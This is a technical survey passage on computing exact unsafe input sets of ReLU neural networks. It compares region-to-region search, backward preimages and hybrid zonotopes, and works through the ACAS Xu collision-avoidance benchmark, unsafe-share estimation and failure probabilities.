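*Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, by Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, presents Veritex, a Python tool for exact and over-approximate analysis. Veritex also includes the code for Yang and colleagues' repair method. For exact analysis, it stores a polytope either as a face lattice, which records all the vertices, edges and higher faces, or as a facet-vertex incidence matrix, a smaller table showing which vertices lie on which flat sides.

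*Veritex* takes a network in one of two common file formats and a property in the format that verification competitions use. According to its documentation, it can return the exact reachable set and the entire unsafe input set, and the user turns on each option separately. The bundled demonstration computes both for a network with three inputs, two outputs and eight layers of seven neurons.

According to the instructions for reproducing the tool's published experiments, verifying all the benchmark instances takes about 2 minutes. Repairing 33 of the 35 unsafe ACAS Xu networks, which means recomputing the unsafe set after each round of retraining, takes about 40 minutes on a machine with 32 GB of memory. Repairing all 35 takes about 280 minutes on a machine with 384 GB. These networks all have the same layers and the same number of neurons, so a network's size is a poor guide to how long its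 unsafe set will take to compute.

### Walking from region to region

The inequalities that define a linear region also show where its neighbours are. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) uses them to explore the input set one complete region at a time, without computing intermediate polytopes.

Their algorithm runs the network on a single starting input and writes down the inequalities of that input's activation pattern. Many of these are redundant because the others imply them. To test an inequality $a \cdot x \le b$, the algorithm maximizes $a \cdot x$ subject to all the others and deletes the inequality if the maximum is at most $b$. Each test requires solving a linear program, but a faster check against the region's bounding box can first remove up to 90% of the redundant inequalities. Each inequality that remains describes a facet, one of the region's flat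 sides. Another region lies on the other side of the facet unless the facet is on the border of $I$.

To cross a facet, the algorithm flips the neuron whose sum is zero there. Sometimes several neurons have to flip together. In the six-neuron network of Stargalla and colleagues, two first-layer neurons receive $y$ and $-y$, so crossing the line $y = 0$ turns one on and the other off. Flipping just one would give a pattern that holds only on the line. Vincent and Schwager prove that a neuron keeps its state unless its zero set coincides with the facet or its sum is zero throughout the current region. In either case, it takes the state that is consistent with the far side.

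The algorithm then lists the new region's facets and repeats. It records the patterns it has found, so it never processes a region twice. Because facets connect all the regions of $I$, it eventually reaches every one. In each region, the usual pull-back gives the unsafe piece, if there is one.

Vincent and Schwager timed the search on four ACAS Xu networks, running each algorithm on a single core. The property forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The face-lattice algorithm in the comparison is Yang and colleagues' 2020 method.

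| Network | Property | Region-to-region search | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,7 | violated | 0.01 s | 6.66 s | 2.15 s | 0.70 s |
| 1,8 | violated | 0.01 s | 5.45 s | 4.32 s | 1.49 s |
| 3,8 | holds | 19.72 s | 9.35 s | 231.28 s | 40.13 s |
| 5,6 | holds | 31.92 s | 17.28 s | 366.39 s | 54.07 s |

The 0.01-second results are times to the first unsafe region, after which the search stopped, so they are little help in estimating how long the complete set would take. The times for the two networks that satisfy the property are a better guide, because the search had to visit every region, as it would to find every unsafe piece. It took about twice as long as the face-lattice algorithm on those networks.

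The method suits computing the complete set because it finds regions one at a time, and each region is final once found. If the computation crashes or runs out of time, the unsafe pieces found so far are still exact, and their union is an under-approximation of the unsafe set. These pieces prove that the network violates the property and show some of the inputs where it does, but they can't prove that any unvisited region is safe.

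The algorithm can also write each finished region to disk and keep only its activation pattern in memory. Vincent and Schwager note that a network with a few hundred neurons can have between $10^5$ and $10^6$ regions in a given input set. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so at one bit per neuron, the patterns of a million regions would take up less than 40 megabytes. Time is a more serious limit than memory. The search took 44 hours, or about 1.7 seconds per region, to find 93,298 regions for a network that models an aircraft steering along a runway by camera.

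### When the search can stay near the unsafe set

The later version of the algorithm can sometimes find a complete preimage while visiting only a small part of the input space. If the preimage is connected, a search that starts inside it needs to expand only from regions that contain part of it. The search also checks the direct neighbours of those regions, but it doesn't visit any others.

If the network is a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous, then every connected set of outputs has a connected preimage. Vincent and Schwager trained a network with two layers of 20 neurons to predict the next state of an oscillator, and found that it was a homeomorphism. To look ten steps ahead, they chained ten copies of it into a network with 33,946 regions. They then computed which states reach, in ten steps, a small set of states known to settle to rest. The restricted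 search visited 2,735 regions and took 1 minute, while the full search took 16 minutes.

Checking that a network is a homeomorphism requires inspecting its affine map on every region, so for a single network the check needs the same enumeration it is meant to avoid. The check was useful here because the one-step network had only 248 regions and a composition of homeomorphisms is also a homeomorphism.

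Most of the networks considered so far aren't homeomorphisms. A homeomorphism can't map two inputs to the same output, but the network in the first worked example was constant on a whole region. Restricting the inputs to $I$ can also split a connected preimage into separate parts, so a search from one part could miss the others. Without a proof that the unsafe set is connected, the algorithm has to visit every region.

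### Starting from the unsafe outputs

The backward method of Matoba and Fleuret needs only two formulas, one for each kind of layer. For an affine map $z \mapsto Wz + b$, the preimage of the polytope $\{v : Cv \le d\}$ is

$$\{z : CWz \le d - Cb\}.$$

For a ReLU layer with $n$ neurons, let $\nu$ be a possible on/off pattern and $D_\nu$ the diagonal matrix with the entries of $\nu$ on its diagonal. Under this pattern the layer multiplies its input by $D_\nu$, so the preimage is

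$$\bigcup_{\nu \in \{0,1\}^n} \{z : C D_\nu z \le d, \;\; z_i \ge 0 \text{ if } \nu_i = 1, \;\; z_i \le 0 \text{ if } \nu_i = 0\}.$$

The preimage of a union is the union of the preimages, so the algorithm can treat each resulting polytope separately at the next layer.

In the example with $y = 2h_1 + h_2$, the backward pass starts from $2h_1 + h_2 \ge 3$. Writing $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the two neurons' sums, the ReLU formula gives four candidates:

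| Neurons that are on | Condition on the sums | Condition on the inputs | Meets the square? |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | $2z_1 + z_2 \ge 3$ | $3x_1 + x_2 \ge 3$ | yes |
| first only | $2z_1 \ge 3$ | $x_1 + x_2 \ge \tfrac32$ | yes |
| second only | $z_2 \ge 3$ | $x_1 - x_2 \ge 3$ | no |
| neither | $0 \ge 3$ | impossible | no |

The sign conditions on $z_1$ and $z_2$ also apply. The two remaining candidates are the same two triangles that the forward search found.

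A backward pass can waste effort on polytopes that no input in $I$ produces. For example, the candidate with only the second neuron on is a valid polytope of hidden values, and the algorithm can't reject it until it compares the result with the input square, where $x_1 - x_2$ never exceeds 2. In a deep network, the backward pass can carry many such polytopes through several layers before ruling them out. A forward pass wastes effort on safe inputs instead, although all its polytopes contain real inputs. Combining the two passes can help. Here, a quick forward bound of 2 on $z_2$ would have removed the candidate immediately.

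The ReLU formula also includes far more patterns than can occur. Matoba and Fleuret's published picture of the preimages comes from a network with 16 neurons and two free inputs. Sixteen neurons have $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ patterns, but if they are in a single layer, their boundaries are 16 lines in the input plane, which divide it into at most 137 regions. A practical program must therefore avoid generating the impossible patterns one by one. Matoba and Fleuret conjecture that computing a preimage takes roughly as much computation as one verification, but they don't prove it.

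Later comparisons with exact preimages have also used small networks. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) reports an average of 131 polytopes for nine networks that advise aircraft on climbing and descending, each with one hidden layer of 21 neurons. For a parking task, *PREMAP* (2024) uses a single layer of 20 neurons because an exact preimage is feasible to compute at that size.

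A preimage computed without reference to $I$ is valid for every input set, much as a stored forward pass can be reused for any set of unsafe outputs. To follow an encounter between two aircraft over about 40 time steps, Matoba and Fleuret propose computing the preimage of each of the five advisories once and intersecting it with the possible positions at every step.

The method they hoped to replace divides the positions into grid cells and, where a cell contains more than one advisory, treats all of them as possible. With 40 divisions per dimension, at least 5.1% of the cells contained more than one advisory, and with 200 divisions at least 1.0% still did. The resulting error can grow from step to step, because positions wrongly counted as reachable lead to more such positions.

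### Leaving the pattern undecided

All the methods so far list polytopes. A hybrid zonotope instead describes the whole union in one formula, by treating the on/off pattern as an unknown. It has the form

$$\{\,c + G\xi + Es \;:\; \xi \in [-1,1]^p, \;\; s \in \{-1,1\}^q, \;\; A\xi + Bs = b\,\}.$$

This resembles a star set with $p$ continuous coefficients $\xi$, plus $q$ switches $s$ that each take one of two values. Fixing all the switches leaves one polytope, which may be empty. The hybrid zonotope is the union of these polytopes over all $2^q$ settings.

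One switch is enough for one ReLU neuron. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, consider a neuron whose sum $z$ lies between $-\alpha$ and $\beta$. Written out, their formula for the sum and the output $h$ is

$$z = -\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(\xi_1 + s) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(1 - \xi_2), \qquad h = \tfrac{\beta}{2}(1 - \xi_2),$$

$$\xi_1 + \xi_3 = 1 - s, \qquad \xi_2 + \xi_4 = 1 + s.$$

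If $s = 1$, the last equation forces $\xi_2 = 1$, because no coefficient can exceed 1. The output $h$ is then zero and $z$ ranges from $-\alpha$ to $0$, so the neuron is off. If $s = -1$, the second-to-last equation forces $\xi_1 = 1$. Then $z$ and $h$ are equal and range from $0$ to $\beta$, so the neuron is on.

Joining these formulas through the layers gives the network's graph, the set of all pairs $(x, f(x))$ with $x$ in the input set. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) uses a different formula for the single neuron but reaches the same total of $N$ switches, $4N$ continuous coefficients and $3N$ equations for $N$ hidden neurons. To obtain the unsafe input set without a search, one adds equations that place $f(x)$ in $U$ and then deletes the rows that describe the output. (Hybrid zonotopes are bounded, so if $U$ is unbounded,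 one first intersects it with a box that contains all the network's outputs.) *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses the same representation, with the same counts, during training.

For an ACAS Xu network, this means 300 switches, 1,200 coefficients and 900 equations, plus a few for $I$ and $U$. Ortiz and colleagues contrast this linear growth with the exponential growth of star sets. The comparison favors hybrid zonotopes because it counts the length of the description but not the computation needed to use it. The expression $\{x \in I : f(x) \in U\}$ is also exact and is even shorter, since it takes no more space than the network and the property. A list of stars contains the non-empty pieces, which can be measured or sampled directly. The hybrid zonotope doesn't show which of its $2^{300}$ (about $2 \times 10^{90}$) switch settings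 give non-empty pieces, or whether any do.

Finding out requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be integers. These problems are NP-hard in general. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which covers a verification tool that supports hybrid zonotopes, describes hybrid zonotopes as transferring the complexity to the solver.

The timings of Zhang and colleagues show this on a small scale. They took a controller with 15 neurons, added limits on its output, and computed the states from which a simple moving system reaches an unsafe region in one to five steps. Building the five sets took 0.045 seconds, and checking whether they intersected the set of starting states took 0.64 seconds. In a second example, these steps took 0.012 and 0.75 seconds. The approach handles several time steps in closed form, and in the first example it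 proved the system safe where two over-approximating methods raised false alarms. But the check only had to determine whether an intersection was empty, which is much easier than listing every piece.

To turn the formula into explicit polytopes, one can fix the switches one at a time and use a solver to check after each choice whether any unsafe input remains. If none does, one drops that choice and everything below it. With $k$ non-empty settings, this takes at most $2Nk$ solver calls, so an ACAS Xu network with 100 such settings could need up to 60,000 mixed-integer programs. Settings that share only a boundary point also count as non-empty, which can increase $k$. Once all the switches are fixed, the activation pattern is known, and the inequalities of the unsafe piece follow directly from the weights. This procedure is very similar to the pruned depth-first search, but it replaces the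 quick over-approximation with an exact test. It therefore never follows a branch that turns out to be safe, but it requires far more computation per branch.

### What remains after an interruption

| Route | Finished result | Held in memory | Left after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, one layer at a time | every linear region, its outputs and its unsafe piece | all polytopes of the current layer | no finished pieces before the last layer |
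| Pruned depth-first search | the unsafe pieces | waiting branches and pieces found | exact pieces, and branches that contain all the rest |
| Region-to-region search | every linear region and its unsafe piece | one pattern per region met | exact pieces, and an unexplored remainder |
| Backward, one layer at a time | the unsafe pieces, for any input set | all polytopes of the current layer | conditions on hidden values |
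| Hybrid zonotope | one formula for the whole set | the formula and the solver's search | the formula, with its pieces still unlisted |

Whether an exact method can deliver some regions before it finishes depends on the order in which it works. A forward pass that goes depth first can do so, and so can a backward pass that takes one polytope all the way to the input before starting on the next. Vincent and Schwager present early results as an advantage of their method over all earlier exact methods, which work layer by layer and deliver everything at the end.

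An interrupted depth-first search gives both a lower and an upper bound on the unsafe area. Suppose the search in the example with $y = 2h_1 + h_2$ stops after finishing the triangle where both neurons are on. It has found an unsafe piece of area 0.125 and proved half of the square safe, but it has yet to process one triangle of area 1. The unsafe area therefore lies between 0.125 and 1.125. The true value is 0.1875, and each further cut or discarded branch would bring the bounds closer to it.

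## What do the unsafe sets of the ACAS Xu networks look like?

The first two complete unsafe input sets published for ACAS Xu networks are unions of 60 and 104 polytopes. Both lie in a five-dimensional input space, so a plot can show only two or three dimensions at a time. The meaning of the sets depends on what the networks do and what the properties specify.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

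ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems. It gives a remote pilot one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains why ACAS Xu needs neural networks. The system's designers had calculated a score for each advisory in millions of possible encounters and stored the scores in a table. Even a thinned-out version of the table held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the table, which cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. In simulated encounters, the networks did better than the table on most measures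 of safety and efficiency.

The table describes an encounter with seven quantities. Each network takes five of them as inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. The other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each combination of five previous advisories and nine times has its own network, for a total of 45. Network 2,8, for example, is for the second advisory and the eighth time.

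Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, one score per advisory. That comes to 13,305 weights and biases per network and about 600,000 across all the networks. In the networks that verification researchers use, the selected advisory is the one with the lowest score, rather than the highest as in the table.

### What the properties demand

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks when they introduced the solver Reluplex in 2017. The first four are:

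| Property | Situation | Input ranges | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intruder is far away and much slower | Distance at least 55,948 ft, own speed at least 1,145 ft/s, intruder's speed at most 60 ft/s | The score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 |
| 2 | As in property 1 | As in property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the highest (worst) score |
| 3 | The intruder is straight ahead and approaching | Distance 1,500 to 1,800 ft, direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, relative heading at least 3.10 radians, own speed at least 980 ft/s, intruder's speed at least 960 ft/s | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest (best) score |
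| 4 | The intruder is straight ahead and flying away, but more slowly | Distance and direction as in property 3, relative heading 0, own speed at least 1,000 ft/s, intruder's speed 700 to 800 ft/s | As in property 3 |

The inputs also have upper limits, such as 60,760 feet for the distance and 1,200 feet per second for the speed of one's own aircraft. Properties 1 and 2 are meant to prevent needless alarms, and properties 3 and 4 to prevent missing ones. For a property 4 example, Yang and colleagues give a relative heading range of 3.1 to 3.14 radians, which means the intruder is approaching rather than moving away.

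### The 60-piece set

Network 2,8 satisfies property 3, so its unsafe input set for that property is empty. To get a nonempty set, Tran and colleagues kept the inputs of property 3 but used a new output condition, under which an output was unsafe if the score for "clear of conflict" was at least 15.8 and the score for "strong right" was at most 15.09.

The reachable set consisted of 421 stars, of which 60 contained such outputs. Once the reachable set was in memory, constructing the 60-piece unsafe input set took 0.99 seconds. Checking the original property 3 on this network, which consists mostly of computing the reachable set, took much longer, at 790 seconds on one core and 31 seconds on 90 cores of a rented server with 384 GB of memory.

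For every input in these 60 pieces, another aircraft is approaching head-on and the network gives a strong right turn a lower score than "clear of conflict". Because the lowest score wins, this is consistent with the original property 3, which only requires that "clear of conflict" not have the best score. The example demonstrates the method and isn't evidence of a fault in ACAS Xu.

The number 421 is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues list 326 linear regions for the same network and property, both with their own method and with NNV, the tool Tran and colleagues used. Neither paper explains the difference.

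### The 104-piece set

Network 1,2 violates property 2. For some inputs, it ranks "clear of conflict" below all four turns, although the intruder is more than ten miles away. Yang and colleagues computed the set of these inputs, which is a union of 104 polytopes.

The network has 45,606 linear regions within the property's input ranges. Each region contains at most one unsafe piece, because the forbidden outputs form a convex set, so about one region in 440 contains a violation. The share of inputs that are unsafe could be higher or lower, because the regions differ in size, and the paper does not give the volume of the unsafe set.

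Yang and colleagues used a desktop processor (an Intel Core i7-6700) with eight parallel processes and 64 GB of memory. Computing the exact reachable set took 92 seconds, and checking it against property 2 took another 0.64 seconds.

### All 45 networks

Yang and colleagues ran six tools on every combination of the 45 networks and the first four properties, with a limit of five hours per combination. The table gives each tool's total running time in seconds, with the number of time-outs in brackets. The verifier ReluVal bounds the outputs over a box of inputs and splits the box when the bounds are too loose. Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode also splits the input range.

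| | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Networks that violate it** | 0 | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| Reluplex | over 462,208 (17) | over 153,292 (2) | 28,454 | 11,880 |
| Marabou | over 335,933 (7) | over 160,024 (3) | 19,466 | 8,470 |
| Marabou, divide and conquer | 99,754 | over 89,294 (2) | over 56,322 (1) | 25,110 |
| ReluVal | 467 | 28,019 | 759 | 56 |
| NNV, exact star sets | over 711,271 (31) | over 370 (31) | 7,457 | 1,157 |
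| Face lattice | 31,312 | 255 | 511 | 296 |

The first row gives the face-lattice results. Reluplex reported 40 violations of property 2, one of them a false alarm.

Of the 36 networks for which the previous advisory was a turn, 34 violate property 2, compared with five of the nine for which it was "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues had tested property 2 only on those 36 networks.

Properties 3 and 4 both fail on networks 1,7, 1,8 and 1,9, the three networks that the original definitions exempt. These networks handle encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least a minute before they lose vertical separation, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice. An unsafe set computed for one of these networks correctly describes the inputs that violate the property, but it is doubtful that the property should apply to that network.

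The running times are not directly comparable. Reluplex and the ordinary mode of Marabou ran as single processes, while the other tools used eight processors. The face-lattice time for property 2 leaves out the time spent computing the reachable sets, which Yang and colleagues reused from property 1. NNV's 370 seconds cover only the 14 networks whose reachable sets it had finished.

For properties 1 and 2 together, the face-lattice method took 31,567 seconds and ReluVal took 28,486. ReluVal only checks whether a property holds, so computing the complete reachable sets took little extra time here. But three networks account for 98% of ReluVal's time on property 2, and on most of the others it found a counterexample in a fraction of a second. For an engineer who only needs to know whether property 1 holds, ReluVal is much faster. It took less than eight minutes for all 45 networks, while the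 face-lattice method took almost nine hours.

The number of linear regions explains NNV's 31 time-outs on property 1. NNV finished all 14 networks with up to 154,449 regions and none of the 31 with 181,291 or more. Network 4,6 had the most regions, 1,295,596, and the face-lattice method took 39 minutes on it. Properties 3 and 4 cover much smaller input ranges. The networks had between 88 and 70,631 regions for property 3 and at most 19,143 for property 4, and NNV finished every one.

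### Results from other exact methods

Vincent and Schwager's region-to-region search gave the same verdicts as the face-lattice method on the four networks they tested for property 3.

*Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) stores each polytope as a list of its vertices. On a machine with 40 processors and a limit of 24 hours per network, its exact algorithm proved property 1 for 43 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other two. Those 43 networks therefore had no unsafe set to trace back for this property.

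In the same experiment, an implementation of the 2017 algorithm of Xiang and colleagues timed out on all 45 networks. Two over-approximating methods finished but returned "violated" for every network, which is wrong for at least 43 of them. Zago and colleagues did not compare against the face-lattice method, which had settled all 45 networks three years earlier in a total of less than nine hours.

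The researchers were surprised to find that their exact algorithm ran faster than their over-approximation. The over-approximation has fewer polytopes to process because it merges all those in a layer into a single convex one. By the third layer of one ACAS Xu network, however, that polytope had 313,286 vertices, while the exact algorithm had 149 polytopes with 2,502 vertices in total. The computation needed to work with a polytope in this format depends on its number of vertices, so the many simple polytopes took less computation than the single complicated one.

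### Why researchers keep using these networks

ACAS Xu is a realistic task with networks small enough for exact methods. Each network has only five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, so it usually has at most about a million linear regions, even over a wide range of inputs. Checking four properties on each of the 45 networks gives 180 yes-or-no problems. Some take a fraction of a second and others take hours, so they distinguish fast tools from slow ones.

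Once the first results were available, later authors could compare their methods with earlier ones by using the same problems. Zago and colleagues tested only property 1 because it was the only one on which they could compare their algorithm with others. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, also used the ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark in its early editions.

All 45 networks have the same architecture and approximate parts of the same table, so 45 successes are much weaker evidence that exact reachability works in general than successes on 45 unrelated controllers would be. The networks are also prototypes trained on an early version of the ACAS Xu table.

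### A violated property is not a collision

Each of the four properties concerns the scores at a single moment, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call properties of this kind "only sanity checks", which do not guarantee safety over time.

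The input ranges show that the connection is loose. Under property 2, the aircraft would take at least 44 seconds to meet even if they flew straight at each other at the highest speeds allowed. The immediate result of a violation is an unnecessary turn. Under property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees in that time, so even the right advisory comes too late if the aircraft are at the same altitude.

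A single unsafe input may not change the advisory, because ACAS Xu allows for sensor error by considering several possible states of the encounter and choosing the advisory with the best weighted score (Julian et al., 2018). A very thin unsafe piece could therefore have no effect, but a wide one could contain all the states considered.

Julian and Kochenderfer analyze the network together with the motion of the aircraft to find out whether two aircraft could have a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their method divides the possible states into small cells and uses ReluVal to find every advisory the network might give in each cell. It then works out which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeats this step until a near collision becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing. If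 the set stops changing and contains no near collision, the system is safe for all time, provided the aircraft stay within the assumed limits on acceleration and turning.

Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to two simplified systems of their own because parts of the ACAS X family were not public. The first, VerticalCAS, tells pilots to climb or descend. They proved it safe against an intruder in level flight, even when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared.

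Adding a pilot delay of three seconds made near collisions reachable. The network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an earlier advisory. A rule against repeated reversals solved the problem. Checking single inputs would not have revealed this fault, because each advisory can be reasonable for the state in which the network gives it.

The second system, HorizontalCAS, gives turn advisories like those of ACAS Xu. Finding the possible advisories for its 74.1 million cells took 14.8 billion ReluVal queries and 227 processor-hours. The analysis then proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart, but only for an intruder that is slightly slower and flies straight. Relaxing the turning limits slightly made the proof fail. The method over-approximates what the aircraft can do, so a failed proof doesn't show that a collision can happen.

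Another approach is to build the motion of the aircraft into the property. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) calls an advisory "safeable" if the pilot can follow it for one second and still avoid a near collision, by either the strongest reversal or the strongest reinforcement of the advisory. The network violates the property if it gives an advisory that isn't safeable when a safeable one exists.

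Julian and colleagues tested an earlier version of VerticalCAS by dividing the relevant inputs into 42,032 small regions and running Reluplex on each. Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 regions, or 9.4%. Most involved the advisory "clear of conflict". Among the advisories that followed "clear of conflict", counterexamples were most common about seven seconds before the aircraft lost horizontal separation. Some counterexamples may be false alarms, because Julian and colleagues had to enlarge the dangerous regions slightly to describe them with linear inequalities.

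A violation of this property is much closer to a collision than a violation of the four ACAS Xu properties, because the network may have removed the last way to avoid a collision. Reluplex returned only one point per region, often on the region's edge, so the results show roughly where the violations are but not how far they extend. These networks each have four inputs and 270 hidden neurons, slightly fewer than the ACAS Xu networks, so computing their complete unsafe input sets may well be feasible.

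## What can be learned from the set that one counterexample does not show?

The complete unsafe input set is useful for questions about all the unsafe inputs together, such as how many there are, how bad the worst one is and how close they come to normal operation. An engineer can answer some of these questions with less computation by sampling or using an ordinary verifier, and can check whether a single input is unsafe just by running the network on it.

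### The unsafe share

The network in the earlier worked example had two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, and its output $y = h_1 + h_2$ was unsafe when it was 1 or more. The three unsafe pieces have a total area of 1.25, or 31.25% of the input square.

With more inputs, a program can find the volume of each piece by triangulation. It cuts the piece into simplices, which are the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles. A simplex in $n$ dimensions has $n+1$ corners $v_0, \dots, v_n$ and the volume

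$$\frac{1}{n!}\,\bigl|\det(v_1 - v_0, \dots, v_n - v_0)\bigr|.$$

In the example, the piece with both neurons on has four corners. The line from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to $(1, -1)$ cuts it into triangles of area $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$, so its area is 0.75. The number of simplices grows quickly with the dimension, and a standard triangulation of a five-dimensional box has 120 simplices.

Sampling is simpler and doesn't need the set. One draws $n$ inputs uniformly from $I$, runs the network on each and counts the unsafe ones. If the true unsafe share is $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so 10,000 samples would estimate the 31.25% with a standard error of about half a percentage point. Uniform samples can easily miss a very small unsafe set. Once the pieces are known, one can instead sample inside each piece's bounding box, so that even a tiny piece receives samples.

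*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) gives the exact share of inputs that are unsafe for three ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2. The exact figures come from a counting tool that divides the inputs into boxes. The last column shows the guaranteed range that the paper's own algorithm reached in an hour.

| Network | Unsafe share of the inputs | Time for the exact count | Range after one hour |
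|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 1.12% to 1.75% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.08% to 0.29% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 1.97% to 2.57% |

The unsafe share of network 5,8 is about 15 times that of network 4,9.

In their 2021 repair experiments, Yang and colleagues tracked the unsafe share of two HorizontalCAS networks during retraining. After each round, they estimated the share from a large number of samples and plotted it alongside the network's accuracy. The unsafe share tended to fall until the networks were safe, after 11 rounds for one and 14 for the other, and accuracy seldom dropped below its original level. The exact analysis found no unsafe piece left, which established that the unsafe share had reached zero, something sampling alone could not have shown.

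Yang and colleagues did not plot such curves for their rocket-landing controllers because they found that sampling worked poorly with nine inputs. The standard error above does not depend on the number of inputs, so the problem may have been that the unsafe shares were very small.

A designer can also write an acceptable share into the requirement. *PREMAP* defines a quantitative property as a triple $(I, O, p)$ of an input set, a set of desired outputs and a proportion. The network satisfies it if

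$$\frac{\operatorname{vol}\{x \in I : f(x) \in O\}}{\operatorname{vol}(I)} \ge p.$$

In the paper's example, a network decides which of four parking lots a vehicle is in. With $I$ as the first lot and $p = 0.9$, the network must classify at least 90% of that lot's area correctly. The two-neuron network is safe on 68.75% of its square, so it would satisfy its own property at $p = 0.65$ but not at $p = 0.7$.

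Setting $p = 1$ is slightly weaker than requiring the ordinary property, because it still allows a set of unsafe inputs with zero volume, such as a single point.

### From volume to failure probability

To find the probability of failure when some inputs are likelier than others, one integrates the input distribution's density $q$ over the unsafe pieces:

$$\Pr(x \in S) = \sum_\pi \int_{P_\pi} q(x)\,dx.$$

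The pieces may share borders but must not otherwise overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use the fact that this integral is easy for a box if the inputs are independent and normally distributed. With means $\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the probability of the box $[a_1, b_1] \times \dots \times [a_n, b_n]$ is

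$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac12\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{b_i - \mu_i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_i}\right) - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_i}\right)\right],$$

where erf is the error function, which most mathematical software includes.

Suppose both inputs of the two-neuron network have mean 0 and standard deviation $\tfrac14$. Every input with $x_1 \ge \tfrac12$ is unsafe, because $h_1 + h_2$ is at least $(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1$. These inputs form a box whose probability, by the formula, is about 2.3%. The rest of the unsafe set is two small triangles to the left of the box, which add about 0.2%. The probability of failure is therefore about 2.5%, although 31.25% of the square is unsafe. If the mean moves to $(\tfrac12, 0)$, the probability rises to about a half.

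The formula does not work for pieces with slanted sides. Boetius and colleagues note that splitting on neurons produces such pieces and that integrating over them takes a lot of computation. *BaB-prob* (2025), which splits on neurons, also reports that calculating the probabilities analytically can be slow in high dimensions.

Star sets can carry a probability through the network. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) describes a ProbStar, a star set whose coefficients $\alpha$ follow a normal distribution. Its probability is $\Pr(C\alpha \le d)$, the chance that the coefficients satisfy the star's inequalities. Since a given $\alpha$ refers to the same input at every layer, an unsafe output star has the same probability as the set of inputs that produce it.

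Li and colleagues compared ProbStar with their own method, which divides the inputs into boxes, on nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs. For network 4,7 they proved that the probability of a safe output lies between 91.3% and 97.9%, so it fails on at least 2.1% of inputs. (They describe the violation as "clear of conflict" having the lowest score, the reverse of the standard property 2. This is probably a slip, since "clear of conflict" is usually the right advice in that situation.)

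The intervals for the rocket-landing controllers were much wider, from 8 to 65 percentage points, and an interval of 65 points is too wide to tell us much about how safe a controller is.

A controller's input distribution is hard to establish because its actions affect which inputs it receives next. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, address this by also modelling the system's motion. Like Julian and Kochenderfer, they use a verifier to find every action the network might take in each cell of states. They then combine these actions with the probabilities of the possible next states, always assuming the worst action, to get an upper bound on the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state. A plain reachability analysis would mark the system as unsafe even if that probability were extremely low.

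### The worst violation and the nearest failure

How far a network's output goes beyond the limit may matter more than how often it does so. Let $U = \{y : Hy \le h\}$, with each row $H_r$ scaled to length 1. The distance from an unsafe output $y$ to the nearest safe one is then the smallest of the numbers $h_r - H_r y$. To find the worst violation in a piece $P_\pi$, one solves the linear program

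$$\text{maximize } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \in P_\pi, \quad h_r - H_r(A_\pi x + c_\pi) \ge t \text{ for every } r,$$

and then takes the largest $t$ over all pieces. In the two-neuron example the largest output is 2, which is 1 above the threshold. The network produces it along the whole right-hand edge of the square.

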